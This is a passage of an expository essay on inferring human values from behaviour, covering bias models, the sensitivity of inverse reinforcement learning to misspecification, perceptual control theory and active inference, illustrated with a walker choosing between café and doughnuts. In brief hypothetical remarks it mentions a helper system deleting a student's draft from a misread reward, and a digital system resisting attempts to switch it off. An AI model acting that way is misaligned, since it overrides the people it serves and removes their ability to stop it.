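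Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 subjects who already knew the walker's habits rated avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of such a detour. Another 40 people saw the detour without that background, on a map where a noodle shop along the way was closed. They more often suggested that the walker had wanted noodles and had not known about the closure, or had preferred the route's destination or the walk itself. The model and the subjects agreed on the three leading types of explanation.

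In the last experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one taking the detour to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, even though the walker had chosen doughnuts more often, and 54% of the subjects also said the walker preferred the café. With so few subjects, 54% can't be distinguished from an even split, but it does show that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

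These experiments test whether the model's judgments match people's, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work. The model also rests on the normative assumption that the values before discounting, 10 and 6, are what Ana wants and that her discounting is a failing. Someone who thought that living for the moment was one of Ana's values could accept all of the model's predictions and still reject this assumption.

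Mistakes can even help an observer infer a person's values, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes the person makes. In one example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their route does not show which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. An observer who knows that this person is over-optimistic learns more about their preferences than about the rational person's.

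### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a system that assumes the wrong ones can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it after several long nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A system that accounts only for impatience might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

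They tried to learn the planner itself with a neural network. To get around the theorem, they first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who maximises a reward behaves the same in every task as someone who minimises its negative. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then let it adjust to the person's behaviour.

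The tests used twelve simulated agents on small maps: an optimal agent, five agents with different biases, and a noisy version of each of these six. The researchers inferred each agent's rewards, planned optimally for those rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| Method | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
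| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards, without that start | 2.6% |

The final row illustrates the theorem. When the network did not start from an optimal planner, it found a planner and rewards that together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were useless for helping the agent. Yet this version predicted actions best. For the optimal agent on maps with rearranged walls, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Selecting a method by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that learned nothing about what the agent wanted.

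Learning the planner introduces error, because the network only approximates planning. For the optimal agent, an exact planner recovered rewards worth 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the network when it was given some of the rewards. But the exact planner relied on the assumption of optimal choice, and its score fell to 8.7% for a noisy version of that agent, while the network scored 91.4%. Shah and colleagues favour combining learning with what psychologists already know. They did not test real people, whose biases may well differ from one task to the next.

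### What a slightly wrong model costs

Every model of a person will be a little wrong, so the usefulness of this approach depends on whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. Two groups have reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether they do.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, then for any model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. For example, suppose Ana sets a dial somewhere between 0 and 1, and the observer sees a single setting. Suppose also that people with one rare taste are a billion times likelier than the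 model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny window around that one. If the window is narrow enough, their behaviour as a whole hardly differs from the model. But the observed setting is overwhelming evidence of the rare taste, which the observer misses by relying on the model.

Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely, and they prove a bound on the error under certain conditions. Let *D* be the average divergence between the person's true behaviour and the model. Then the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2*D*/*c*, where *c* measures how sharply the observed actions single out one reward, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. The result requires behaviour to change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues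 found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but their simulations of short-sighted, overconfident and half-trained agents behaved as the bound predicts.

They also recorded ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled pilots would misjudge where they wanted to land. As the researchers adjusted their model from one of a skilled pilot towards one that matched the players' real behaviour, the error in inferring the pad's location shrank steadily.

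Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. By this measure, no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including noisy rationality, can guarantee that a small error in the observed policy leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. For example, someone who barely prefers the café to doughnuts might choose the café 50.1% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference might choose it 49.9% of the time. Their policies are almost the same, but their reward functions rank policies in opposite orders. A mistake about such a faint preference may do little harm, which makes the result less alarming. But assuming that the rewards are large does not rule out the problem, because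 most of a large reward may be shaping, which has no effect on choices.

Skalse and Abate's result about patience is harder to dismiss. They proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward about half the maximum distance from the true one. The same holds for any error about how actions lead to new situations. In Ana's choice between left and right, *l* is the worth of a left turn and *d* is the extra worth of the café. If the observer takes her discount factor to be 0.5 when it is really 0.51, her 73% of left turns appears to require *l* + 0.5*d* = 1. One solution is *l* = 101 and *d* = −200. A helper who plans with this reward and her true discount factor gets 101 − 102 = −1, and steers her right when she wants to go left. A wrong estimate of the amount of noise does not cause this problem, because it only rescales the reward.

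We could object that nobody values a left turn at 101 and a café lunch at −200. Skalse and Abate agree that excluding strange rewards may remove some of the danger, as long as the observer doesn't accidentally exclude the true one. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that the data determine a single reward, which is rarely true, and for measuring error by the distance between parameters, which can be tiny even for rewards with opposite rankings.

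The two results are compatible. In the spacecraft game, the only unknown was the position of a pad along a line, and with so little to infer, a better model helped. The pessimistic theorems apply to an observer who allows for almost any reward function. Inferring a person's values in general looks far more like the second case. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

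### An agent that is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A person new to a town tries several places for lunch before finding out which they like, so their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such an agent's choices without seeing its rewards.

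They consider two kinds of learner. The first, a *no-regret* learner, may do worse than the best fixed choice, but its total shortfall grows more slowly than time. If the total shortfall is 10 after 100 lunches and 100 after 10,000, the average shortfall per lunch has dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. An observer can do almost as well as this learner by always predicting that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the learner's, or at most 1 more for each situation when there are several.

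But the observer cannot count on learning anything else. Suppose the newcomer orders soup every day. They may like only soup, or they may like every dish equally. They have no regret in either case, and any estimate of their rewards will be far from the truth in at least one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's total error can therefore grow in proportion to time, in which case the average error does not shrink.

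The other kind of learner is noisily rational, and its estimates of its own rewards gradually converge to the truth. It keeps choosing inferior options, but less often the worse they are, so the observer can infer the options' relative rewards from how often each is chosen. If the newcomer has eaten at the café half the time and at each of two other places a quarter of the time, the observer takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the logarithms. With the noise set to 1, this gives 0.46 for the café and −0.23 for each of the others. Once the learner has tried every option, the observer's total error grows roughly with the square root of time, provided the learner's own total error grows no faster. The observer's average error then shrinks towards zero, though slowly if some options are rarely chosen.

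Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that an observer could also predict this learner's eventual choice probabilities with a similar guarantee. As with the optimist near the hole, the agent that keeps making mistakes reveals more than the one that stops, as long as the observer knows what form the mistakes take. Both guarantees also assume that experience removes all of the agent's errors except random slips. Ana doesn't fit that assumption on the temptation account, because she still goes into the doughnut shop after years of knowing which lunch she prefers.

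## Values as the set points of feedback loops

Every method so far models Ana as maximising something, even if she does it badly. A thermostat instead holds a room near a chosen temperature by turning the heater up or down as needed. Some psychologists and AI researchers believe that living things consist largely of feedback loops like this, and that an agent's values are the levels its loops maintain. If they are right, an observer can learn what Ana values by finding what stays constant while her actions vary.

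### How a loop holds something steady

A *negative feedback loop* holds a variable, such as the temperature of a room, near a level called the *set point*. A sensor measures the variable, and the difference between the measurement and the set point is the *error*. The error drives an action, such as heating, that pushes the variable back towards the set point.

Suppose the set point is 20 degrees and the room is at 20 without any heating. Someone then opens a window, which would cool the room to 15 degrees if the heater stayed off. The heater adds 9 degrees for every degree of error. If the room settles *x* degrees below the set point, the heater is adding 9*x* degrees, so

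*x* = 5 − 9*x*,

which gives *x* = 0.5. The room settles at 19.5 degrees, and the heater makes up the other 4.5. The 9 is the *loop gain*. For a disturbance *d* and a loop gain *G*, the remaining error is *d*/(1 + *G*), so a higher gain means a steadier room.

An observer who has never looked inside the thermostat can use the formula in reverse to infer the loop gain. If the open window should have cooled the room by 5 degrees but cooled it by only 0.5, something is opposing the cooling with a loop gain of 9.

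In *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) based a theory of behaviour on feedback loops. Powers, a control engineer, noticed that an animal's actions vary far more than their results. A rat that has learned to press a lever moves left or right depending on where it starts, and lifts its paw or pushes down depending on whether the paw is beside the lever or already on it, but the lever goes down every time. Powers concluded that animals control what they sense, doing whatever makes it match an internal target.

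### Guess, disturb, compare

This theory comes with a method of inference, which Powers called the *test for the controlled variable*:

1. Guess which variable the agent is controlling.
2. Work out from physics how far some disturbance would move that variable if the agent did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable really moves.
4. If it moves about as far as predicted, drop the guess. If it moves much less, refine the definition of the variable until the movement is as small as possible.

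In Powers's example, a soldier stands at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should raise the arm about 30 degrees, but the arm moves only 1 degree, which implies a loop gain of 29. In experiments Powers published in 1978, people typically had gains of about 30 or more, so they cancelled roughly 97% of each disturbance.

The test can distinguish between similar hypotheses about what an agent is controlling. *Ensoul* (2023) gives the example of intercepting a moving object, where the agent might be controlling the speed of the object's image or its acceleration. The evidence suggests that the agent controls the speed.

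It can also separate an agent's goals from the side effects of its actions. When a rat presses a lever for food, it also closes an electrical circuit. Powers argued that if an experimenter breaks the circuit and delivers the food some other way, the rat will do nothing to restore the current. But if a harness holds the rat back on its way to the lever, the rat will strain forwards.

The same method could show whether Ana turns left for the café or for the sunny side of the street. Suppose the observer closes the pavement on the left. If she walks round the block to the café, she is controlling where she eats. If she looks for another sunny street, ending up at the café was a side effect of seeking the sun. Swapping the premises of the café and the doughnut shop was the same kind of disturbance.

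When a feedback loop controls well, an observer can learn a lot from its responses about the disturbance but very little about the controller. A thermostat with a gain of 9 responds to the open window with 4.5 degrees of heating, and one with a gain of 99 responds with 4.95. Both figures are close to the 5 degrees that the window takes away. Powers called this a behavioural illusion. Psychologists who chart an animal's responses to stimuli may be charting the physics of its surroundings. The illusion does no harm to an observer who only wants to know the set point, but it is a problem for one who hopes to learn from Ana's reactions how her mind works.

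*Ensoul* points out other limits of the test. The test identifies what an agent is controlling during one task, but it does not list every variable the agent could control, show how to change a set point, or predict when the agent will switch from one variable to another. A thorough search would need a great many disturbances. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) proposes virtual environments for this purpose, because a program can vary a scene smoothly and repeatably while recording what a person does.

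Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to this test, because Ana's reactions to disturbances are part of her policy. The thermostat's behaviour is also consistent with that of an agent that wants to avoid 20 degrees and always picks the wrong action. Calling 20 degrees its target assumes that its actions serve its goals. Most people will accept that assumption for a thermostat, but whether Ana's actions serve her goals is what's in dispute when she walks into the doughnut shop.

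### Loops that set targets for other loops

Suppose an officer orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. A brief push still barely moves his arm, so a loop is still holding it in position. But over several seconds, the arm drifts upwards and sideways as the helicopter approaches. The arm stops if the helicopter hovers, and the soldier keeps pointing at the helicopter wherever it flies. Powers inferred that a second loop controls the angle between the soldier's arm and his line of sight. This second loop changes the set point of the arm-position loop, so the arm-position loop doesn't resist the movement.

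An observer can go up such a hierarchy by asking why the agent does something, and down it by asking how. The soldier raises his arm to point at the helicopter, and perhaps he points at it to obey the order. To raise his arm, he has to control the forces in his muscles. Each step is a guess that needs its own test, with a disturbance that affects the higher variable but not the lower ones. *PCT and Beyond* (2016) notes that engineers tend to focus on single loops that regulate a machine's output, and build such hierarchies much less often.

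Powers thought that the highest set points are inherited and represent basic conditions for survival, although in people they probably specify far more than food and water. The psychologist Hayne Reese objected in a letter to *Science* that the model leaves open where the other set points come from, so it gives no reason to think that people can resist conditioning by others. The objection matters for value inference because a set point that an advertiser installed would pass the test as easily as one Ana chose for herself.

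### Good as the feeling of low error

In 2019 Gordon Worley, looking for a foundation for AI alignment, proposed that human values come from a hierarchy of feedback loops in the brain. In his account, each loop predicts its own input, and the predictions that are fixed or nearly fixed are the set points. A loop sends a positive signal up the hierarchy when its prediction error is low, a negative signal when its error is high, and a neutral one when it has too little information. People call the way these signals feel "good", "bad" or "neutral". Ana might have mixed feelings at the shop door because, as she approaches the doughnuts, the error falls in one loop and rises in another.

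Worley accepted that nobody can infer values without a normative assumption, and wanted one that stays close to physical facts. Methods based on behaviour depend on a long chain of inference from Ana's actions to her internal states. If Worley's theory is exactly right, an observer who could measure the relevant neurons would face only measurement error, and would not need a list of Ana's biases. Worley admitted that it was unclear whether the brain consists of such loops, and that because the theory can explain so many feelings, its explanations might be just-so stories.

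Treating the set points of feedback loops as values still requires a normative assumption. A measurement could establish that the error in one of Ana's loops is low, but no recording of her neurons would confirm that low error is good for her.

Worley also appealed to experience in meditation, where every sensation seemed to come with a positive, negative or neutral tone, as the theory predicts. Abram Demski, who discussed the proposal with Worley at length, replied that people can report only the summaries that reach the top of the hierarchy. Such reports are weak evidence about what individual loops lower down are doing.

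Demski's main doubts were about prediction error, since people often seek surprise. Engineers have found it useful to reward learning machines for reaching unpredictable states, because machines that explore learn more. Evolution may have produced a similar reward, and an agent that only avoided prediction error would probably explore too little. Worley answered that curiosity could itself be a loop, with the amount of error in the other loops as its input and some normal amount as its set point. After too many uneventful days, this loop would send a bad signal that we feel as restlessness. Demski thought the signal would get lost, since a loop that steers towards error would have to outweigh or get around all the loops that steer away from it. Worley did suggest that some loops have more influence because of their position in the brain, which might be enough for the curiosity loop to have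 an effect.

Demski pointed out that any agent that knows its surroundings well will appear to like predictability, whatever it values, because it keeps going back to what it likes. So if Ana has lunch at the same café every day, that is not necessarily evidence for Worley's view. A disturbance could help to show whether she values predictability itself. Suppose the cooking at the café gets worse and stays worse. After a week or two, lunch there is as predictable as it was before, so Ana will stay if she cares about predictability and leave if she cares about the soup.

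Worley could reply that Ana has a fixed prediction of good soup, which bad soup violates however often she eats it. But a similar reply would work for anything Ana might value, so "prediction" becomes another name for what she wants. Demski argued that loops can pass targets one way and errors the other without predicting anything. Artificial neural networks learn in roughly this way, with signals travelling forwards and corrections travelling back, whether or not the task is prediction. Worley largely conceded this and was happy to speak of set points instead. Another participant in their discussion suggested that one part of the brain keeps expectations in line with reality, while other loops regulate blood sugar, company and variety. That seems the most plausible version of the idea, because it keeps the hierarchy of loops but drops the claim that they all control the same thing.

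### Goals that expire

Some goals stop mattering once an agent reaches them, and set points handle these badly. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that pursues errors in its own predictions of reward. Let *V*(*s*) be the expected return from state *s*, and let *E*(*s*) be the agent's own estimate of it. When the agent receives a reward *r* and moves from *s* to *s*′, its reward prediction error is

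*δ* = *r* + *γE*(*s*′) − *E*(*s*).

The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these errors. As in reward shaping, the later estimates cancel out, leaving *V*(*s*) − *E*(*s*), the return the agent will get minus the return it expected.

This agent is drawn to goals at which it will do better than it thinks. Suppose a child estimates the return from a maze at 0.3, but could achieve 0.8. The difference of 0.5 makes the maze attractive. Once the child knows the way through, the estimate rises to 0.8 and the attraction disappears. A maze that is obviously easy or obviously hopeless doesn't attract the child, because the child's estimate is already right.

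Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred tasks at which they were improving, and a gambling study in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people felt from moment to moment. He also allows for agents that care partly about the return itself, and he doesn't claim to have a finished algorithm. The prediction errors in his proposal concern reward, and the agent values only pleasant surprises, so it doesn't seek surprise for its own sake. His proposal is still awkward for a theory on which low error is always good.

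This is also a problem for Powers's test, which looks for a state that the agent keeps restoring, as a working thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. Gershman mentions a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs. Looking for a pub he refused to leave would not reveal his goal, because he moved on from each one. An observer might have more luck testing for a higher-level goal, by blocking the road to a pub he had not yet visited and seeing whether he found another way there.

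### Does a thermostat predict anything?

Worley gave up the word "prediction" easily, but free-energy accounts of the brain treat it as essential. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues that describing simple loops as predictions makes them harder to understand. We can describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and using the heater to make the prediction come true. Byrnes asks anyone who likes this description what happens if the thermostat's spring is a little sticky, if the heater can turn on only once an hour, or if two thermostats share one heater, which runs only when both call for heat, or when either does.

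These questions are easy to answer in terms of feedback. Suppose two thermostats in the same room have set points of 18 and 21 degrees. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, it holds the room near 18. If a call from either one is enough, it holds the room near 21. Someone who instead describes the thermostats as predicting 18 and 21 degrees has to go back to the wiring to find out which prediction will come true.

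Byrnes contrasts the thermostat with a computer that forecasts the weather. The computer produces a signal now that should match a different signal later, which is what people usually mean by a prediction. He argues that using the word "prediction" for both obscures something special about the human cortex, which can build detailed models of the world and consult them when planning.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov (2023) answers that control theory suits devices that engineers have designed, but is very incomplete for brains and trained neural networks, which nobody put together part by part. He values the framework for its generality. If goals are beliefs about the future, researchers can use one vocabulary for all agents, including future AI systems whose design they cannot yet know. Byrnes had also described a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold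 and to cool spots when it is hot, and called it "normal" to think of the lizard as a reinforcement learner. Leventov replies that neither this description nor the framework's is normal in advance, and that scientists should use whichever predicts the lizard better. But he thinks the framework will fail as a fully general theory of agency, because most agents cannot fit all their beliefs into one coherent whole. He says it may still remain useful, as Newton's mechanics has.

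Byrnes is more convincing about the thermostat, because saying that it predicts 20 degrees adds no information beyond its set point. Leventov is right that no design document lists the set points of a trained network, but a general vocabulary doesn't supply them either. Someone still has to disturb the network or look inside it to find them.

### Which loops count

After Ana eats the doughnut, her blood sugar rises and her body brings it down again. An article in The Psychologist describes a sugary meal as a disturbance to a variable that the body already controls, so blood sugar passes Powers's test, but few people would say that Ana values a certain concentration of glucose. Her craving also passes, because she tries the bakery next door if the doughnut shop has sold out. Many people would hesitate to call the craving a value. Her promise to a friend to eat no sugar this month passes on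 days when she acts on it, for example by giving away a slice of cake that a colleague leaves on her desk. Most people would count the promise as a value.

The strength of a loop doesn't separate these cases, because Ana's body may well control her blood sugar more tightly than she keeps any promise. A loop's place in the hierarchy doesn't seem to be a better test. Powers wrote that organisms adapt by changing what does not matter to them in order to keep control of what does, which suggests that higher set points are closer to an agent's real values. But the set points at the top of his hierarchy are inherited conditions for survival. If higher set points were closer to her real values, Ana's promise would matter only as a means of meeting those conditions, and breathing would be a better example of a value than honesty.

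Perhaps an agent's values are the set points that it pursues by planning. This definition would exclude the set point for blood sugar but include addictions. Gershman cites research on people who tamper with medical records or go from doctor to doctor to obtain prescription drugs. He also cites a 1985 study of daily heroin users, who consumed about $36 worth a day and organised their working lives around paying for it. Their planning was often excellent, and he suggests that the drug had hijacked their selection of goals.

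Another proposal restricts values to living things, which maintain themselves. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that a digital computer works only because its circuits suppress random fluctuations in their components, so everything a simulated agent does follows from its program. In a living thing, small fluctuations help drive the whole organism's behaviour, and its physics and its thinking are a single process. Kiefer considers this necessary for caring about anything. He also argues that a software agent could rewrite its reward function only if its current one favoured the change, whereas living things can change even their deepest set points, for example through new habits or long meditation practice.

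This view has implications that are hard to accept. Kiefer's notion of life is so broad that he illustrates it with a growing fire, and he accepts that plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings, meaning that they share our basic kind of motivation. He does not think this refutes him, and adds that agreement on particular values also depends on factors like culture and learning history. The view also implies that no AI system on ordinary digital hardware has values, whatever it does. But a digital system that defended some variable against every disturbance, including attempts to switch it off, would be equally hard to stop whether or not it had values. Kiefer worries that the apparent goals of digital systems may not carry over to new situations, so people should not rely on them. Observers can test whether these goals carry over, and the answer may differ between systems.

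Kiefer's criterion does not help with Ana either, because she is alive, and so are all the parts of her that regulate blood sugar, crave doughnuts and keep promises. His point about changing set points is more useful. Over a few months, Ana might weaken her craving by walking to work along a different street, which would suggest that the promise ranks above it. But the craving could also change the promise, if after three weeks of temptation she decided that the promise was silly and dropped it. An observer with a detailed record of both changes would still have to judge which one was the lapse.

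## Preferences as predictions in active inference

A set point is a single level, but most of what Ana cares about comes in degrees and takes planning to get. *Active inference* replaces the set point with a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. The agent favours plans whose predicted results match this distribution. If Ana's prior preference gives the café lunch a high probability, she will tend to walk to the café. Philosophers disagree about whether this distribution is a belief or a desire, but an observer can fit the model to Ana's choices without settling that question.

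### A principle, a theory of brains and a model of decisions

People often run together three ideas that differ in what they cover and in how they could turn out to be wrong.

The *free energy principle* is a way of describing any system that keeps its form over time, such as a bacterium or a person. According to *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), the principle applies only if the system has a statistical boundary between itself and its surroundings, and we can describe it as if it had a generative model of what causes its sensations. We can then rewrite the equations for its behaviour to describe a process that lowers a quantity called free energy.

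*Predictive processing* is the theory that the brain consists of layers that exchange predictions and prediction errors. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) recounts how researchers connected this theory to free energy in 2003 by showing that minimising free energy produces the same error signals. Neuroscientists could still discover that brains work differently, but this would not refute the general principle of minimising free energy.

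Broadly, active inference is a theory of how particular agents put the free energy principle into practice. According to *Resilience and active inference*, applied researchers usually use the term more narrowly for a family of models of how an agent makes decisions when it cannot see the state of the world directly. These are the models that matter for inferring values, because they contain an explicit prior preference.

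### Free energy and beliefs about the present

Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 0.8 to the café being open, and then sees from down the street that its windows are dark. The windows are dark a quarter of the time when the café is open and always when it is closed. The probability of seeing dark windows was therefore 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, and Bayes' rule lowers her probability that the café is open to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

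With two possibilities this is easy, but a realistic model has far too many hidden causes to add up. The agent can instead look for a belief *q* that makes the *variational free energy* as small as possible:

*F* = *D*(*q* ‖ *p*(*s*|*o*)) − ln *p*(*o*).

Here *s* is the hidden state, *o* is the observation, and *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) is the *divergence* of *q* from *p*, which is the average of ln(*q*/*p*) under *q*. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The other term, −ln *p*(*o*), is the *surprise* of the observation. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, and it is lowest when *q* is the distribution given by Bayes' rule. If Ana ignores the dark windows and stays at 0.8, her free energy is 1.11. If she moves to 0.5, it falls to the surprise, −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

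An agent can calculate *F* without already knowing the answer it is looking for, although the formula seems to require it. *F* also equals the average of ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*,*s*) under *q*, and as Levine explains, the agent can calculate this average without summing over all the hidden causes.

So far Ana has only changed her beliefs about the café. To choose a plan, she has to score observations she has not made yet, which requires a different quantity.

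### The parts of the decision model

Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, explain the model with a T-shaped maze. An agent starts in the middle, and one of the two upper arms holds a reward. Once the agent enters an arm it cannot leave. A cue at the bottom of the maze shows where the reward is. The model of this agent has five main parts:

- ***A*** gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The maze has eight hidden states (four locations, with the reward on the left or the right) and seven possible observations.
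- ***B*** gives the probability of each next state after each action. A move changes where the agent is but never where the reward is.
- ***C*** is the prior preference. Schwartenbeck and Friston give the reward a score of 4, an empty arm −4 and everything else 0. The scores are logarithms, so the agent treats the reward as *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable as a neutral observation.
- **The habit prior**, *E*, gives the probability of each plan before the agent considers where it leads. Plans that the agent has often repeated get a higher probability, as *Simulating Emotions* explains.
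- **Precision**, *γ*, sets how strongly the scores of plans influence the choice between them.

If *G* is the score of a plan, with lower scores being better, the agent chooses the plan with a probability proportional to

*E* × exp(−*γG*).

Some versions, including the one in *Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways*, add a term for how well a plan fits the current situation. Researchers in this field call a plan a "policy", although it is a fixed sequence of actions rather than a rule for every situation.

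The score *G* is the *expected free energy*, and it has two parts:

*G* = *D*(*Q* ‖ *C*) + average of *H*(*o*|*s*).

*Q* is the distribution of observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The first part, *risk*, is the divergence of these predictions from the prior preference. The second, *ambiguity*, is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state of the world. A plan has high ambiguity if it takes Ana down a street too foggy for her to tell the café from the bank.

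We can rearrange the same score. Risk equals the average of −ln *C* minus the entropy of *Q*, where entropy measures how uncertain the predicted observations are. Subtracting the ambiguity from this entropy leaves the *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects its observations to teach it about the hidden state. Therefore

−*G* = average of ln *C* + information gain.

In the maze, the cue reveals which of two equally likely answers is correct, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. This gain can lead the agent to the cue even if it plans only one step ahead.

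### From utilities to probabilities

Any ordinary utility function *u* over a finite set of observations can serve as a prior preference. Let

*p*(*o*) = exp *u*(*o*) / Σ exp *u*(*o*′),

so that *p* is proportional to exp *u*. Taking logarithms gives ln *p*(*o*) = *u*(*o*) minus a constant that is the same for every plan. The average of ln *C* is then expected utility in another notation. Levine points out that nothing is lost in this step for any bounded utility.

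The scale of the utilities matters in active inference. Utilities of 10 for the café lunch and 6 for the doughnut give probabilities of about 98% and 2%, while utilities of 1 and 0.6 give about 60% and 40%. Both pairs represent the same preferences for an expected-utility maximiser, but in active inference they describe agents that can choose differently.

### Why this is not expected utility

Suppose Ana's prior preference is 0.8 for the café lunch and 0.2 for the doughnut. She can see perfectly well what she is eating, so there is no ambiguity and *G* is just the risk. If she is certain to get the café lunch, *G* is ln(1/0.8) = ln 1.25. If a coin decides, *G* is

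½ ln(0.5/0.8) + ½ ln(0.5/0.2) = ½ ln 1.5625 = ln 1.25.

She is therefore indifferent between a guaranteed café lunch and a coin flip. She most prefers a gamble that gives her the café lunch 80% of the time.

| Plan | Average of ln *C* | Entropy of the result | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café for certain | −0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Coin flip | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 80% café, 20% doughnut | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
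| Doughnut for certain | −1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

An expected-utility maximiser with ln *C* as its utility function would look only at the first column of numbers and choose the certain café lunch, since no gamble can beat its own best result on average. The score here differs from expected utility because it includes the entropy. When there is no ambiguity, all the uncertainty about the result counts as information to gain, so the score rewards Ana for learning how the gamble turned out, even if she can't use the answer. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) distinguishes more generally between objectives that make the desired observations as likely as possible and divergence objectives, which make the whole spread of observations match the desired one, including outcomes that the agent only moderately likes.

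The two rules converge as the prior preference gets sharper. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) multiplies the utilities by a number *β* before turning them into probabilities. As *β* grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only decides between plans whose expected rewards are equal. If Ana's prior preference were 99.9% for the café, her ideal gamble would give her a doughnut once in a thousand lunches.

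Some supporters of active inference conclude from results like this that expected utility is a special case of their theory. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, disputes the examples they use. One is the maze, where an expected-utility maximiser supposedly ignores the cue because it does not care about information. If a reward is worth 1 and the wrong arm −1, guessing has an expected utility of 0, while visiting the cue and then collecting the reward has a utility of 1. An agent that plans both steps will visit the cue even if it does not value information for its own sake.

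Kuhn's own counterexample is less convincing than the lunch gamble. A paraglider can try to climb a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre mountain with a 40% chance, and ends up in a chasm if the climb fails. An active inference agent whose prior preference comes directly from the heights is indifferent, because the two climbs have the same expected height and the same entropy. A cautious expected-utility maximiser picks the safer climb, but so would an active inference agent whose prior preference was built from a cautious utility function. The lunch gamble shows a real difference in the decision rule, because no choice of utilities makes an expected-utility maximiser strictly prefer a gamble to both of its possible results.

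The difference matters to anyone inferring values, because the same choice can support different conclusions. Suppose a friend offers to order Ana's lunch from the café, or to let an app choose for her, with an 80% chance of the café lunch and a 20% chance of a doughnut. Ana picks the app. An observer who thinks she maximises expected utility concludes that she likes the doughnut at least as much as the café lunch. If the observer instead thinks she minimises expected free energy, comparing the two values of *G* shows only that her prior preference for the café lunch is below about 92%, so she might still like it far better than the doughnut.

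### Estimating the prior preference from choices

Fitting such a model to someone's choices is a form of *computational phenotyping*, a method from psychiatry that Schwartenbeck and Friston describe. The experimenter designed the task, so they can set *A* and *B* to match it and estimate only the subject's *C* and precision. Bayes' rule then gives the values that make the subject's choices most probable. The experimenter can repeat this for many people and test, for example, whether patients differ from healthy volunteers. Schwartenbeck and Friston demonstrate the method on choices they simulated using values they had set themselves.

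*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) describes a model that puts the whole prior preference into a single number *λ*. The preferred probability of a reward is

*e*^λ / (*e*^λ + *e*^−λ),

so a *λ* of 0 means no preference and a *λ* of 0.69 gives 80:20. Because information gain keeps the same weight throughout, a higher *λ* also means that the person explores less. A separate parameter measures how much the person relies on habit.

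These parameters can stand in for one another. Recall that Ana turns left to the café on 73% of days and right to the doughnut shop on the rest. If each turn leads to a certain lunch, the logarithm of her odds of turning left is

ln(*E*_left / *E*_right) + *γ* ln(*C*_café / *C*_doughnut),

and 73% means that this comes to 1. Very different settings give the same total.

| | Habit, left : right | Precision | Prior preference, café : doughnut |
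|---|---|---|---|
| Strong taste, loosely followed | 50 : 50 | 0.25 | 98 : 2 |
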